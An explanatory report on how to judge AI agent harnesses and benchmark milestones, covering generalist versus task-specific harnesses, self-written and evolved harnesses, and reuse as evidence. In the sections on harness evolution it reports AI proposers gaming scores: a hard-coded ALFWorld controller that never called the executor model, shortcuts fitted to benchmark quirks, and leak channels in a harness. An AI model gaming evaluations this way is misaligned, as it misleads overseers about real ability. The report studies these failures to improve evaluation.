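All these harnesses are fairly general, apart from the parts that connect them to the games. Judging a milestone often requires knowing whether a task-specific harness did better than a general one would have. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with the same models on several benchmarks. Their generalist harness gives a model web search, a browser, a command line, Python, a file editor and a tool for asking questions about images. It makes a new plan every four steps and stops after 200 steps. The team added only what each benchmark needed, such as instructions on the answer format.

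The comparison between a generalist harness and task-specific ones was meant to cover three benchmarks, but a data leak in the airline harness ruled one out. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers, the task-specific harness had prompts written for that work. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, the task-specific harness had its own commands for editing code. The task-specific harnesses did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on the first benchmark and 11 of 12 on the second. The generalist harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

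The team's appendix also has incomplete results for two benchmarks that it left out of this comparison. The table gives average scores, calculated from the appendix, for the models that ran in both harnesses.

| Benchmark | Task-specific harness ahead | Average, task-specific | Average, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 9 of 12 | 26% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software) | 11 of 12 | 42% | 15% |
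| ScienceAgentBench (analysing scientific data) | 7 of 7 | 26% | 12% |
| GAIA (general research questions) | 3 of 9 | 40% | 46% |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist harnesses are substantially less accurate than specialised ones. This holds for software repair and scientific data analysis, but the difference was small for reproducing papers, and the generalist harness scored higher on GAIA. GAIA's questions need a broad mix of searching, reading and reasoning, so general tools suit them. The other harness tested on GAIA was a research agent, which was not very specialised.

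The results for individual models make the software gap harder to interpret. Anthropic's models lost between 8 and 30 points when they moved from the specialised harness to the generalist, while OpenAI's lost between 34 and 48. One OpenAI model, o3, fell from 46% to 0%, and its evaluation with the generalist cost $586. A drop that large could mean that the model needed the specialised commands or that it couldn't work with the generalist's interface at all, and a judge would have to read the logs to find out which.

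Chance could also explain some of the differences. Because of high costs, the team relied on a single run in most cases, and one task is worth about 2 points on either of the first two benchmarks. If the harnesses were equally good, a given one would win at least 9 of 12 independent comparisons about 7% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, so both results are somewhat less surprising than these figures suggest.

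Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from the same leaderboard and found that most task-specific harnesses improved accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. They warn that these harnesses may be overfit to their benchmarks. They also note that their results depend on the generalist used as the baseline. A better generalist might have closed much of the gap.

Later results on CORE-Bench Hard support this caution. Nicholas Carlini submitted an updated harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, with Claude Opus 4.5, it far outperformed the harness specialised for reproducing papers, though corrections to the grading also contributed to the improvement. The leaderboard's team checked the results and declared the benchmark solved.

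The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* shows mixed results for older models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47% with Claude Code and 29% in the specialised harness, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% in the specialised harness. A specialised harness can therefore help one model and hold back another, even when the same company made both.

### Coding agents against plain loops

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a different outcome. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, usually runs them in two general harnesses of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one call to the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the best one. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues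 that METR's setup is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's tests therefore miss progress that comes from better harnesses.

METR measured the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate how much of a difference chance could explain, METR used bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results with some counted more than once and others left out.

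Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but METR doesn't consider either difference statistically significant.

METR checked for several problems that could have favoured its own harnesses. It inspected tasks where the commercial agents did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens allowed, so it ran the test again with 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed.

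METR's comparison may have put the commercial harnesses at a disadvantage. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might use Codex much better. It says its connections to the commercial agents were still rough, and it had a stake in showing that its usual measurements were sound. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 had done better in Triframe, so METR compared each model's commercial harness with the stronger of its own two. Running without a user may also have hurt the commercial agents, since people normally check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

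All four harnesses can handle many tasks, so the comparison mainly tests whether designing a harness for one family of models helps. There was no clear sign that it did for these two models on these tasks. The lack of a significant difference makes it hard to argue that METR's scores would have been far higher with commercial agents, but it doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, particularly with only two models.

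Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code than with the specialised harness, but in METR's tests it did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct, a plain loop. The simplest explanation is that the specialised harness, which researchers built for much older models, was holding Opus 4.5 back. Nobody has confirmed this by running Opus 4.5 with ReAct on the same 45 CORE-Bench papers.

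### Transfer to longer tasks and new subjects

Some harnesses may help a model generalise beyond familiar tasks. In a recursive language model (RLM), the harness keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, passes them to fresh language model calls, and combines the answers. For example, an RLM could count how many of 10,000 questions concern places by labelling them in batches of 50 and adding up the results. A list eight times as long needs eight times as many batches, but each call still gets a familiar task.

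In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this separately with the plain model, the RLM and two other harnesses. The plain model often did better on the short training tasks but struggled on the long ones. The RLM's scores on long tasks stayed close to its scores on short ones. They also tried three changes of subject, such as training on writing styles and testing on mathematics problems, and the RLM transferred best in all three.

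The team chose the tasks in each pair because they shared an underlying method, so the results don't show transfer to unrelated work. The team also trained the model separately in each harness, so this part of the study doesn't hold the model fixed. To compare the same model across harnesses, a judge can use the team's scores from before training, averaged over eight long and difficult benchmarks.

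| Harness, before training | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the input given to the model directly | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi, a coding agent | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Code tools without calls to other models | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| RLM | 15.3 | 46.1 |

The harnesses ranked in opposite order for the two models. The RLM was the worst choice for the weaker model and the best for the stronger one, which delegated work to other calls more reliably. A judge who tested only the weaker model would have concluded that the RLM hurt performance.

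Training the models in the RLM on short tasks raised these averages by 7 points for the weaker model and 2.4 for the stronger one, though the stronger model's scores fell on three of the eight benchmarks. A final version of the stronger model reached 58.5, which is 12.4 points above its untrained score. But its training tasks came from Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen separate public examples from the benchmarks and copied the methods those examples required. This gain is evidence that training on substitute tasks works, but it is weaker evidence of general ability than the tests on longer inputs, because the training targeted those eight benchmarks.

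### Choosing a fair pair of harnesses

The right pair depends on what the judge wants to know, and a large gap means something different for each.

| Pair of harnesses | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|
| A minimal interface, and the maker's usual memory features | The model needs help remembering its work, which customers can also get |
| A general product, and the same product with prompts or tools for the benchmark | People's knowledge of the benchmark raised the score |
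| A specialised harness, and a general one from another team | The specialised design helps, or the general one suits the model badly |

The second pair is the most useful for judging a milestone because only the tailoring changes. To check the Strands Agents result, a tester could run Opus 5 on the same hidden games with the full runner and with a reduced version that only supplies the grids and carries out the moves. If the reduced version also scored near 100%, the claim about a minimal harness would be convincing. If it scored 40%, much of the result would depend on the log, the instructions and other parts people designed around the games.

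The two runs should use the same tasks, reasoning setting and budget. An equal budget can still favour a harness that needs fewer tokens, so the test is worth repeating with a larger budget, as METR did. The two runs can also use different models under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced a DeepSeek model with a newer version without changing the name, and that another service could switch between more and less precise copies of a model between calls. Running both harnesses in the same period, with the same provider and a recorded model version, reduces this risk.

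Neither harness should fail for trivial reasons. A harness that stops silently when the provider limits its requests will get a low score that doesn't reflect its design. The tester should read the logs of tasks that only one harness solved, and repeat the runs if the scores differ by only a few tasks. Testing a second model is also valuable, since the RLM results show that a harness can help one model and hurt another.

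Gundlach and colleagues recommend that leaderboards use the harness people will deploy if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and the best of several harnesses if the aim is to find a model's maximum. In the second case, the tester should choose the harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another, so that a lucky run doesn't inflate the result.

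## Judging harnesses that a model writes for itself

A parser that works for only one puzzle game used to mean that a programmer had studied that game. Now a model can study the game and write the parser itself. The judge therefore has to ask who tailored the code, because code made for a single task may reflect the model's ability rather than a person's.

### Tools that Astra built while playing

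ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in its two official harnesses and in PRO-LONG, the research harness that inspired much of the Strands Agents design. PRO-LONG gives the model a sandbox, an isolated space where it can run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote board parsers, models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. In longer runs, it combined these into small software libraries.

TU93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` for navigation, then added the rules of combat in `combat_solver.py` and the movements of the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared the predictions with what the game displayed, so a mismatch could reveal a mistaken rule.

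Astra wrote `patrol_solver.py` itself, and had to work out how the patrols moved before it could do so. The file contains special rules for one game, which a reader looking for signs of tailoring would flag. But under Chollet's definition of intelligence, most of its contents come from experience during the task rather than from priors. Discounting the file as a bespoke harness would penalise Astra for the learning that the benchmark is meant to measure.

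This is still weak evidence by itself. ARC Prize describes the tools but gives no score for the PRO-LONG runs. It also cautions that these runs measure the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. TU93 is a public game, so Astra may have seen it in training. And people built PRO-LONG, even if Astra wrote the tools inside it.

### The product and the process

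A judge should assess a self-written harness separately from the process that made it. The product is the harness, or a tool such as `patrol_solver.py`. The process includes the model that writes the code, its coding environment and instructions, the feedback it receives, and the rule for keeping or discarding a version. A process can be highly reusable even if each product works on only one task. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, for example, the same loop produces a different search program for each problem.

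Suppose a model writes a harness that schedules nurses at one hospital. A tester would run that harness unchanged at other hospitals to find out whether it is general. To test whether the model's process for writing harnesses is general, the tester would have the model write a new one for a different job, such as assigning aircraft to routes, from the same starting instructions. The nursing harness could fail at assigning aircraft, but that wouldn't count against the process.

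People still choose the practice tasks for such a process, write the scoring code, supply the starting harness and decide how many rounds to run. These contributions belong in the inventory of fixed parts and per-problem inputs, along with any help from a stronger model.

### How harness evolution works

Harness evolution automates the work of an engineer who improves a harness by studying its failures. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, describe the standard loop:

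1. An executor model attempts a set of tasks, called the search set, in a starting harness.
2. A proposer reads the scores and the records of each attempt, then edits the harness's prompts, tools or code. The proposer can be the same model or a stronger one.
3. The executor attempts the search set again in each new version.
4. The system adds the new versions, records and scores to a history that the proposer can use in the next round.
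5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest score on the search set, or on a separate validation set.

The executor's weights stay the same throughout, so any change in its score comes from the harness, apart from chance.

One evolved harness for software repair warned the model whenever a command changed no files, and told it not to assume that the edit had worked. This advice is useful in any repository. The harness also warned the model that a patch was too large if it added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful repairs in the search set had usually been short. That rule could discourage correct but longer repairs elsewhere. Adding each warning raised the search score, so a loop that selects by score alone would keep both.

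### Whether revisions help on new tasks

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested the question in their title, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran nine combinations of model and reasoning setting three times each, independently, which gave 27 lineages. Each lineage consists of an initial harness and two revisions.

Each model wrote its harness in OpenCode, a general coding tool, starting from a minimal repository with instructions for communicating with the games. The model couldn't play the games while coding. A controller tried the harness on two games and returned error reports, which the model could use for up to ten repairs. The harness then played five development games. The model received the code, the record of play, the scores and the costs, and could revise the harness or leave it unchanged. A second and final round of play and revision followed.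 All three versions also played 20 held-out games, but the model never received those results. No human edited the code or gave advice between stages.

| | Five development games | Twenty held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the initial harness | 26.13 | 24.54 |
| Average change after two revisions | +8.42 | +2.80 |

The 95% interval for the held-out change runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit or a useful one. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the development and held-out changes the adaptation gap, which was 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Someone who saw only the development games would have estimated three times the improvement measured on the held-out games.

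Lineages varied widely around these averages. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness budgeted actions and handled memory, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, the model's revisions cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because the score of one finished harness typically varied by about 4 points when Lehmann and Vahdati ran it ten times.

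The models never chose to leave a harness unchanged, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. If the experimenters had kept whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, the average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and nine lineages would have kept their initial harness. They devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test, but it suggests that part of the weakness was in deciding when to accept a revision.

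A model may also be much better at building a harness than at revising one. In the same study, harnesses that Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Opus 5's own harnesses averaged only 39.95 on the held-out games after two revisions. Tycho, a harness that people had steered, scored 100 on every public game with the same model and setting. The comparison favours Tycho, because Lehmann and Vahdati helped develop it and used all the public games to choose its policy, but it still shows that Opus 5 could play far better than it did in the harnesses it wrote.

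They also tested some harnesses with a model other than the one that wrote them. Sol's harnesses did not raise the scores of two weaker models, Terra and Luna. Harnesses written by a Sonnet model scored near zero even when Sol was the player. A low score can therefore come from a poor player or a poor harness, and swapping models helps distinguish the two.

The experiment cost at least $18,129, or about $670 per lineage, including the test games. Adding another lineage would take little human effort, since the main extra expense is computation. But the experiment tested one process, with only two revisions, on one benchmark whose public games may have appeared in the models' training data.

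*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found even less transfer on command-line tasks. The team split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate across three models was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The team had also switched off a component that searches outside sources for ready-made harnesses, to test what the system could learn from feedback alone.

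### Remembering a solution and learning to find one

Longer practice might help more than two revisions do. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave systems a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest ARC benchmark. In each puzzle, the system must apply an unstated rule to a grid and produce the resulting grid. The rules return at intervals with new grids, so the system can reuse a saved program for a rule but not a saved answer. Every demonstration and every wrong answer counts against the system.

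After the stream, the team froze each system and tested it on new grids for the 25 familiar rules and on 100 unfamiliar tasks. It compared how much feedback each system used with how much the same system used when its memory was wiped before each puzzle. The table gives the reduction for three of the systems as a share of the wiped-memory amount, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar tasks |
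|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, keeping notes in its harness | −1% (−4 to 3) | −1% (−5 to 3) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, with expert guidance to save a program for each rule | 74% (64 to 84) | 7% (−2 to 16) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with its weights trained during the stream | 57% (48 to 67) | 29% (23 to 35) |

GLM's guided harness saved programs that could solve the same rules again, but it did not become measurably better at unfamiliar tasks. None of the other harness methods transferred measurably either, although the familiar and unfamiliar rules share many building blocks that a system could in principle have reused.

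Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model, so the training result is less independent than it looks. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar tasks in the harness and 31 in a plain loop, so part of the gain came from learning to use the harness. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness, which is more than it had solved in the plain loop, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

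Lenton and colleagues mostly tested fairly small models, and the harness's Python skills, including one called "refine", failed to load. Their results therefore don't show that a stronger model in a fully working harness would fail to transfer what it learned.

### Gains from shortcuts and extra attempts

Even when an evolved harness scores higher, the reason may have little to do with a better design. Ding and colleagues divide the gain, ΔS, into three parts:

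ΔS = O + T + G.

O is overfitting, the part of the gain that disappears when shortcuts specific to the benchmark are disabled. T is the part that the original harness could have achieved with as much computation as the evolved one uses. G is the remainder, which may include improvements that would help on other tasks.

For one small model on software repair, the evolved harness solved the equivalent of 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the original harness did. Disabling the patch-size rule reduced this gap by about 3 tasks. Giving the original harness the same computation reduced it by about 3 more, leaving about 7. Any gain from warnings about failed edits is part of these 7.

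Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, and 21 had statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. An AI agent identified the shortcuts and a person reviewed its work, so the split depends on their judgement of what counts as a shortcut. The rest of the gain isn't proof of generality. In two of the software-repair cases, the method attributed none of the gain to overfitting or extra computation, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

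The most extreme shortcut appeared in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent finds household objects and moves, cleans, heats or cools them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the proposer, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, was supposed to carry out the tasks. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the search set. By then it contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for handling them, and it never called Qwen.

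This controller still succeeded in 93.3% of held-out games. The games included task types missing from the search set, such as cooling an object, but the code already had a rule for using the fridge. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 knew this well-known benchmark from its training. Common knowledge about fridges would also have been enough to write that rule. Either way, the score is no evidence of Qwen's ability and little evidence of how the process would do in an unfamiliar world. The held-out games couldn't expose this problem because they came from the same simulator and had the same objects, commands and rules.

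Counting calls to the model would have exposed it immediately. A tester could also change the rules, for example so that objects cool in a cellar instead of a fridge. A system that explores could discover the change, while a controller with a fixed recipe would keep going to the fridge.

A shortcut in a benchmark of research mathematics was easier to miss. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three evolution systems found this pattern, which also held in the test set. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions with such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. This difference can't be seen from its overall score of about 60%.

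Extra attempts can explain a gain even when the model takes no shortcuts. Wang and colleagues compared evolving a harness with simpler uses of the same budget on Terminal-Bench. Without access to the tests that check the answers, the model solved 68.2% of tasks in the original harness and 67.4% in the evolved one. It solved 72.3% when it made five independent attempts in the original harness and chose the best. When the tests were available to guide the work and select the answer, five independent attempts reached 82.0%, and repeatedly revising the solution reached 87.1%. The evolved harnesses reached 79.0%, even when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

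This comparison spreads everything spent on evolution over a single set of tasks. If people reused an evolved harness on thousands of tasks, the spending per task would become small, whereas they would have to run the extra attempts again for each task. But that advantage depends on the harness helping with new tasks, and in the team's held-out test it didn't.

### Where adapting the harness does help

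Wang and colleagues got a much better result when the model could adapt its harness to each ARC-AGI-3 game. They began with a simplified version of VISTA, a visual harness that people had designed for the benchmark. In one condition, the harness stayed fixed and the model could improve only its approach to the game. In the other, the model could also write memories, skills and tools as it played. The model could take up to 2,000 actions per game in both conditions.

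With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 with the fixed harness to 77.5 with the adaptable one, and the adaptable harness did better in 19 of the 25 games. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When the models could change only the harness's memory, the averages were 59.3 and 25.9, so the new skills and tools made a large difference. One tool the models wrote compared successive frames of a game.

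The scores are the best that each system reached during a run, so they aren't comparable with official results. VISTA's designers had also worked with the public games, but both conditions started from the same harness, so their knowledge of the games can't by itself explain the difference between the conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench has less room for improvement because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of its solvable tasks. Unfamiliar games reward new tools and give detailed feedback on whether they work.

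STITCH assembles a harness for each task from tested parts instead of writing new code every time. In *Composing Task-Specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a model study failures on development tasks and write parts to prevent them. The system kept a part only if it improved results. For a new task, another model reads the instructions and chooses suitable parts, and a conventional program connects them. If the combination is invalid and the model can't correct it, the system uses the original harness.

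Choosing a harness's parts for each task can beat a fixed design. Suppose a part raises the success rate by 10 points on 30% of tasks but lowers it by 2 points on the rest. Using it every time gives an average gain of 1.6 points (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2). Using it only where it helps raises the average gain to 3 points. A harness that changes from task to task can therefore come from a general process that chooses its tools well.

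On 45 Terminal-Bench tasks not used in development, STITCH raised the success rate from 60.0% to 72.2%. Choosing parts at random gave 63.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right ones. On 100 software repair tasks, STITCH raised the rate from 73.0% to 80.5%, but OpenAI's Codex harness reached 79.0%. Each system made two attempts per task, so the lead over Codex is 3 successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance.

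Kuang and colleagues also tried parts developed for software repair on the Terminal-Bench tasks. These parts raised the success rate by 11.1 points, almost as much as the full library did. The researchers had adjusted the descriptions of when to use each part on separate Terminal-Bench tasks, so some preparation was specific to the new benchmark. But the parts' code stayed the same, so this is better evidence of reuse than success on more software repairs would have been.

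### Growing a harness from a minimal start

A harness that starts with almost no strategy leaves less room for people's knowledge. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a scaffold that could call a model and some tools but contained no plan for solving tasks. An optimizer model examined groups of failures and could edit only the functions involved in them and add a few new ones. The system periodically tested the harness on 50 separate tasks and undid recent edits if the success rate fell.

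The team grew one harness for web research and another for operating websites, using 200 training tasks for each. It tested them on 50 unseen tasks of the same kind, with three executor models. The grown harnesses had the highest average success rate in five of the six comparisons. In a shorter experiment with one run per version, the harness solved 36% of the final tasks with the periodic check and 22% without it. Ding and colleagues found validation less dependable. Choosing a version by its validation score improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other 6.

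On the website tasks, the grown harness succeeded about 45% of the time with each executor, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. An ordinary tool-using loop succeeded 30.0% of the time with the largest model and 6.7% with the smallest. The grown harness is clearly useful, but its nearly constant score suggests that success depended mostly on its code rather than on the executor. The code included separate routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, and called the medium-sized model fewer than twice per task on average. An audit like the one Ding and colleagues ran could show whether those routines would work on websites outside the benchmark.

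The process has a better claim to generality than either harness. It produced, from the same minimal start, a single pipeline for research questions and a collection of specialised routines for websites. But these are only two kinds of work, and the people who designed the process chose both.

Karten's Continual Harness also worked in two domains, Pokémon games and ARC-AGI-3, though its ARC-AGI-3 score was modest. Lenton and colleagues credit prime-agent, the harness in their puzzle experiments, to Karten and others. They note that researchers have usually evaluated each self-improving harness in its own way, which makes it hard to compare how well these harnesses transfer what they learn.

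### What to hold out

The tasks that a tester should hold out depend on what the developer claims.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What has to be new |
|---|---|---|
| The finished harness is general | The harness's code | Tasks that played no part in writing or selecting it |
| The process can make a good harness for a new task | The model, starting harness, instructions, library of parts and editing rules | Tasks that nobody used while designing the process |
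| The process improves with practice | Everything except what the system has stored or learned | Unseen tasks, attempted both with and without that material |

A team can overfit the process of writing a harness as well as the harness itself. If it tries ten sets of instructions for a harness-writing model and keeps the set that scores best on its benchmark, it has tailored the process to that benchmark, even if the model writes every line of the final code. Testing the instructions on new tasks shows whether they work more widely, provided that the team doesn't revise them after seeing the results.

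A process that adapts during a task can still receive feedback from a held-out task. Astra had to interact with TU93 to learn how its patrols moved. The tester should allow that interaction but record how many attempts, scores and hints the system receives, and give any competing method the same. If the environment also supplies correct answers or allows unlimited retries, a high score may show only that the system had enough chances to search.

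To test Astra's toolmaking in this way, ARC Prize could freeze PRO-LONG and its instructions, then run Astra on hidden games with an empty workspace. It could then repeat the runs, once with the tools from TU93 already in the workspace and once with code execution switched off. If Astra did well from the empty workspace and the old tools added little, its success would be due to its ability to make new ones. If it did just as well without running code, the tools would be a poor explanation for its success.

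## Deciding how much weight reuse should carry

A model can use a process that works on many games to write code that is useful for only one. A judge should therefore give weight to reuse only where there is good reason to think it predicts something, rather than simply rewarding reusable code and discounting bespoke code.

### The argument from untried tasks

The case for reuse rests on three premises:

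1. A milestone matters for what it predicts about tasks that nobody has tried.
2. People can run a reusable harness on those tasks after supplying only the per-problem input.
3. People can't run a bespoke harness on them without new design work.

If all three are true, a success in a reusable harness should be better evidence about untried tasks than the same success in a bespoke one.

DeepMind's history illustrates the third premise. People had to build FunSearch and then AlphaEvolve before one system could work on both AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication problem and the moving sofa problem.

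The argument has a gap, because a harness that runs on a task may still fail at it. Anyone can start a command-line agent on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in number theory, but that is no reason to expect a proof. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the success rate on the tasks people have tried will roughly carry over to the ones they haven't. Only a record of attempts on varied tasks can support this. AlphaEvolve has such a record, with improvements on about a third of its problems, but a harness that has solved only one problem does not, even if it could run on any task. The judge should therefore give weight to demonstrated reuse, and very little to a design that merely allows it.

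### What a bespoke success can prove

One objection is that a bespoke success still proves the model can do the hard step. A single success refutes the claim that a model can't do something, however much help it had with the rest of the task.

The ARC Prize Foundation itself reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1% on TR87 with the Duke harness. The 0% could have meant that the model couldn't read the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the higher score that neither the model's perception of the frames nor the interface format was holding models back. The harness didn't need to be useful anywhere else to show this.

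How much a success with a bespoke harness proves depends on whether the model or the harness did the hard step. In the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 still had to work out the rules of TR87, whereas the foundation's replay harness left the model nothing to work out. Even when the model did the hard step, the success shows only that it can do so with that kind of help. The next task would need similar help, and reusing the harness there gives evidence about whether it already provides that help.

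### Narrow loops and hidden help

A loop can also be reusable only within a narrow class of tasks. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective on large groups of loosely related problems, such as shape-packing problems.

This limits what reuse can predict, but reuse also helps to find the limit. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that mathematicians could one day run such a tool on large classes of problems and label the ones it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard". The label would be informative because the same tool would have attempted every problem. If engineers built a new system for each problem, a failure might only mean that one system was badly built.

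Reuse in very different fields is better evidence that a harness works on a wide class of problems than reuse in similar ones. NVIDIA used the same underlying design, AVO, in a seven-day run that tuned code for attention, a central calculation in language models. It later used AVO on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The two tasks have little in common except that both give a program clear feedback. But NVIDIA chose both fields and announced both results as successes, so we can't estimate a success rate from them.

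Another objection is that a reusable loop can hide what experts contribute. For Nikodym sets, the AlphaEvolve team gave the system hints from a research paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction as code. It succeeded after a few hundred rounds, with slight improvements for small primes. The same loop worked without hints on other problems, so a count of problems wouldn't distinguish results that used hints from those that didn't. People can also help by withholding information. When the team wanted a rule for all sizes of a problem, it sometimes showed AlphaEvolve its best earlier solutions only for small sizes, because this led to programs that generalised better.

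A harness can also help an agent by accident. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a harness with no hand-coded logic for any particular game. The agent writes a Python model of the game, checks it against what it has seen, simplifies it and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. But the agent had broad access to the computer it ran on, and earlier versions of the harness left channels through which it could get information it wasn't supposed to have. Rodionov audited these channels and closed the ones he found. Checking the code only for game-specific rules would not have revealed them.

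These cases are a good reason to examine the inputs before counting reuse as evidence of generality, but they don't favour bespoke harnesses, which can receive the same hints and have the same leaks. A bespoke harness can also contain its designer's solution in its code.

### When tailoring becomes cheap

If people can adapt a harness to a new task in an afternoon, a bespoke harness may be almost as useful as a general one. Symbolica (2026) used its Agentica kit on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles about six weeks before its ARC-AGI-3 result, with an agent written in 350 lines of Python. The table gives the company's own scores on the public puzzles. The fourth column shows the agent's gain as a share of the points the model originally missed.

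| Model | Without the agent | With the agent | Missing points recovered | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% | $1.37, then $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% | $2.05, then $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% | $3.81, then $6.94 |

The agent recovered a similar share of the points each model had missed without it. Its gain fell from 21 points with the weakest model to 6 with the strongest, but this may not mean that better models have less use for such an agent. A short piece of tailored code was still worth having for the strongest model, at nearly twice the cost per task.

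The effort formula counted hours of human work per problem, whatever the outcome. To compare what two approaches achieve, the judge can divide the success rate by the hours. Suppose a reusable harness succeeds on a share p of new problems and takes m hours for each, while bespoke harnesses succeed on a share s and take B hours each. Leaving aside the one-time work of building the reusable harness, they produce equal numbers of successes per hour when

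p/m = s/B.

Suppose a reusable harness solves 30% of problems with 4 hours of work on each, and bespoke harnesses solve 60% with 400 hours on each. With 4,000 hours, people could try the reusable harness on 1,000 problems and solve about 300, or build ten bespoke harnesses and solve about 6. If building a bespoke harness took only 8 hours, they could build 500 and also solve about 300. If only ten problems mattered, bespoke harnesses would be the better choice, because people could expect to solve 6 of them instead of 3.

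Easy tailoring therefore weakens the practical case for reuse more than it weakens the value of reuse as evidence, because something still has to make the tailoring easy. If a model writes each harness, people reuse the process of writing them, and that process can be tested on new tasks. If skilled engineers write them, the forecast for the next task depends on having those engineers. Tailoring also usually needs practice tasks and feedback, which a one-off job may not provide. When Lehmann and Vahdati had models revise their own harnesses, the average gain on new games was about a third of the gain on the practice games.

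### When the harness supplies most of the performance

A harness can be general and still account for most of a score. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on a Python kit for building agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a setup where agents save notes and write executable models of the games. The same model scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's own harness, and only 38.3% with OpenAI's memory features turned on.

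*Schema* (2026) reports equally large gains from a harness in which agents learn an unknown environment by writing programs that describe it. Across four combinations of model and setting, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. The paper also reports results for each model in its maker's ordinary coding agent, which could keep notes and run code. OpenAI's Codex completed 15 of the 25 games with Sol, and Claude Code completed 14 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Schema completed all 25 with each model. A product that people already use for other work was therefore enough for more than half the games, but the rest needed a more elaborate design.

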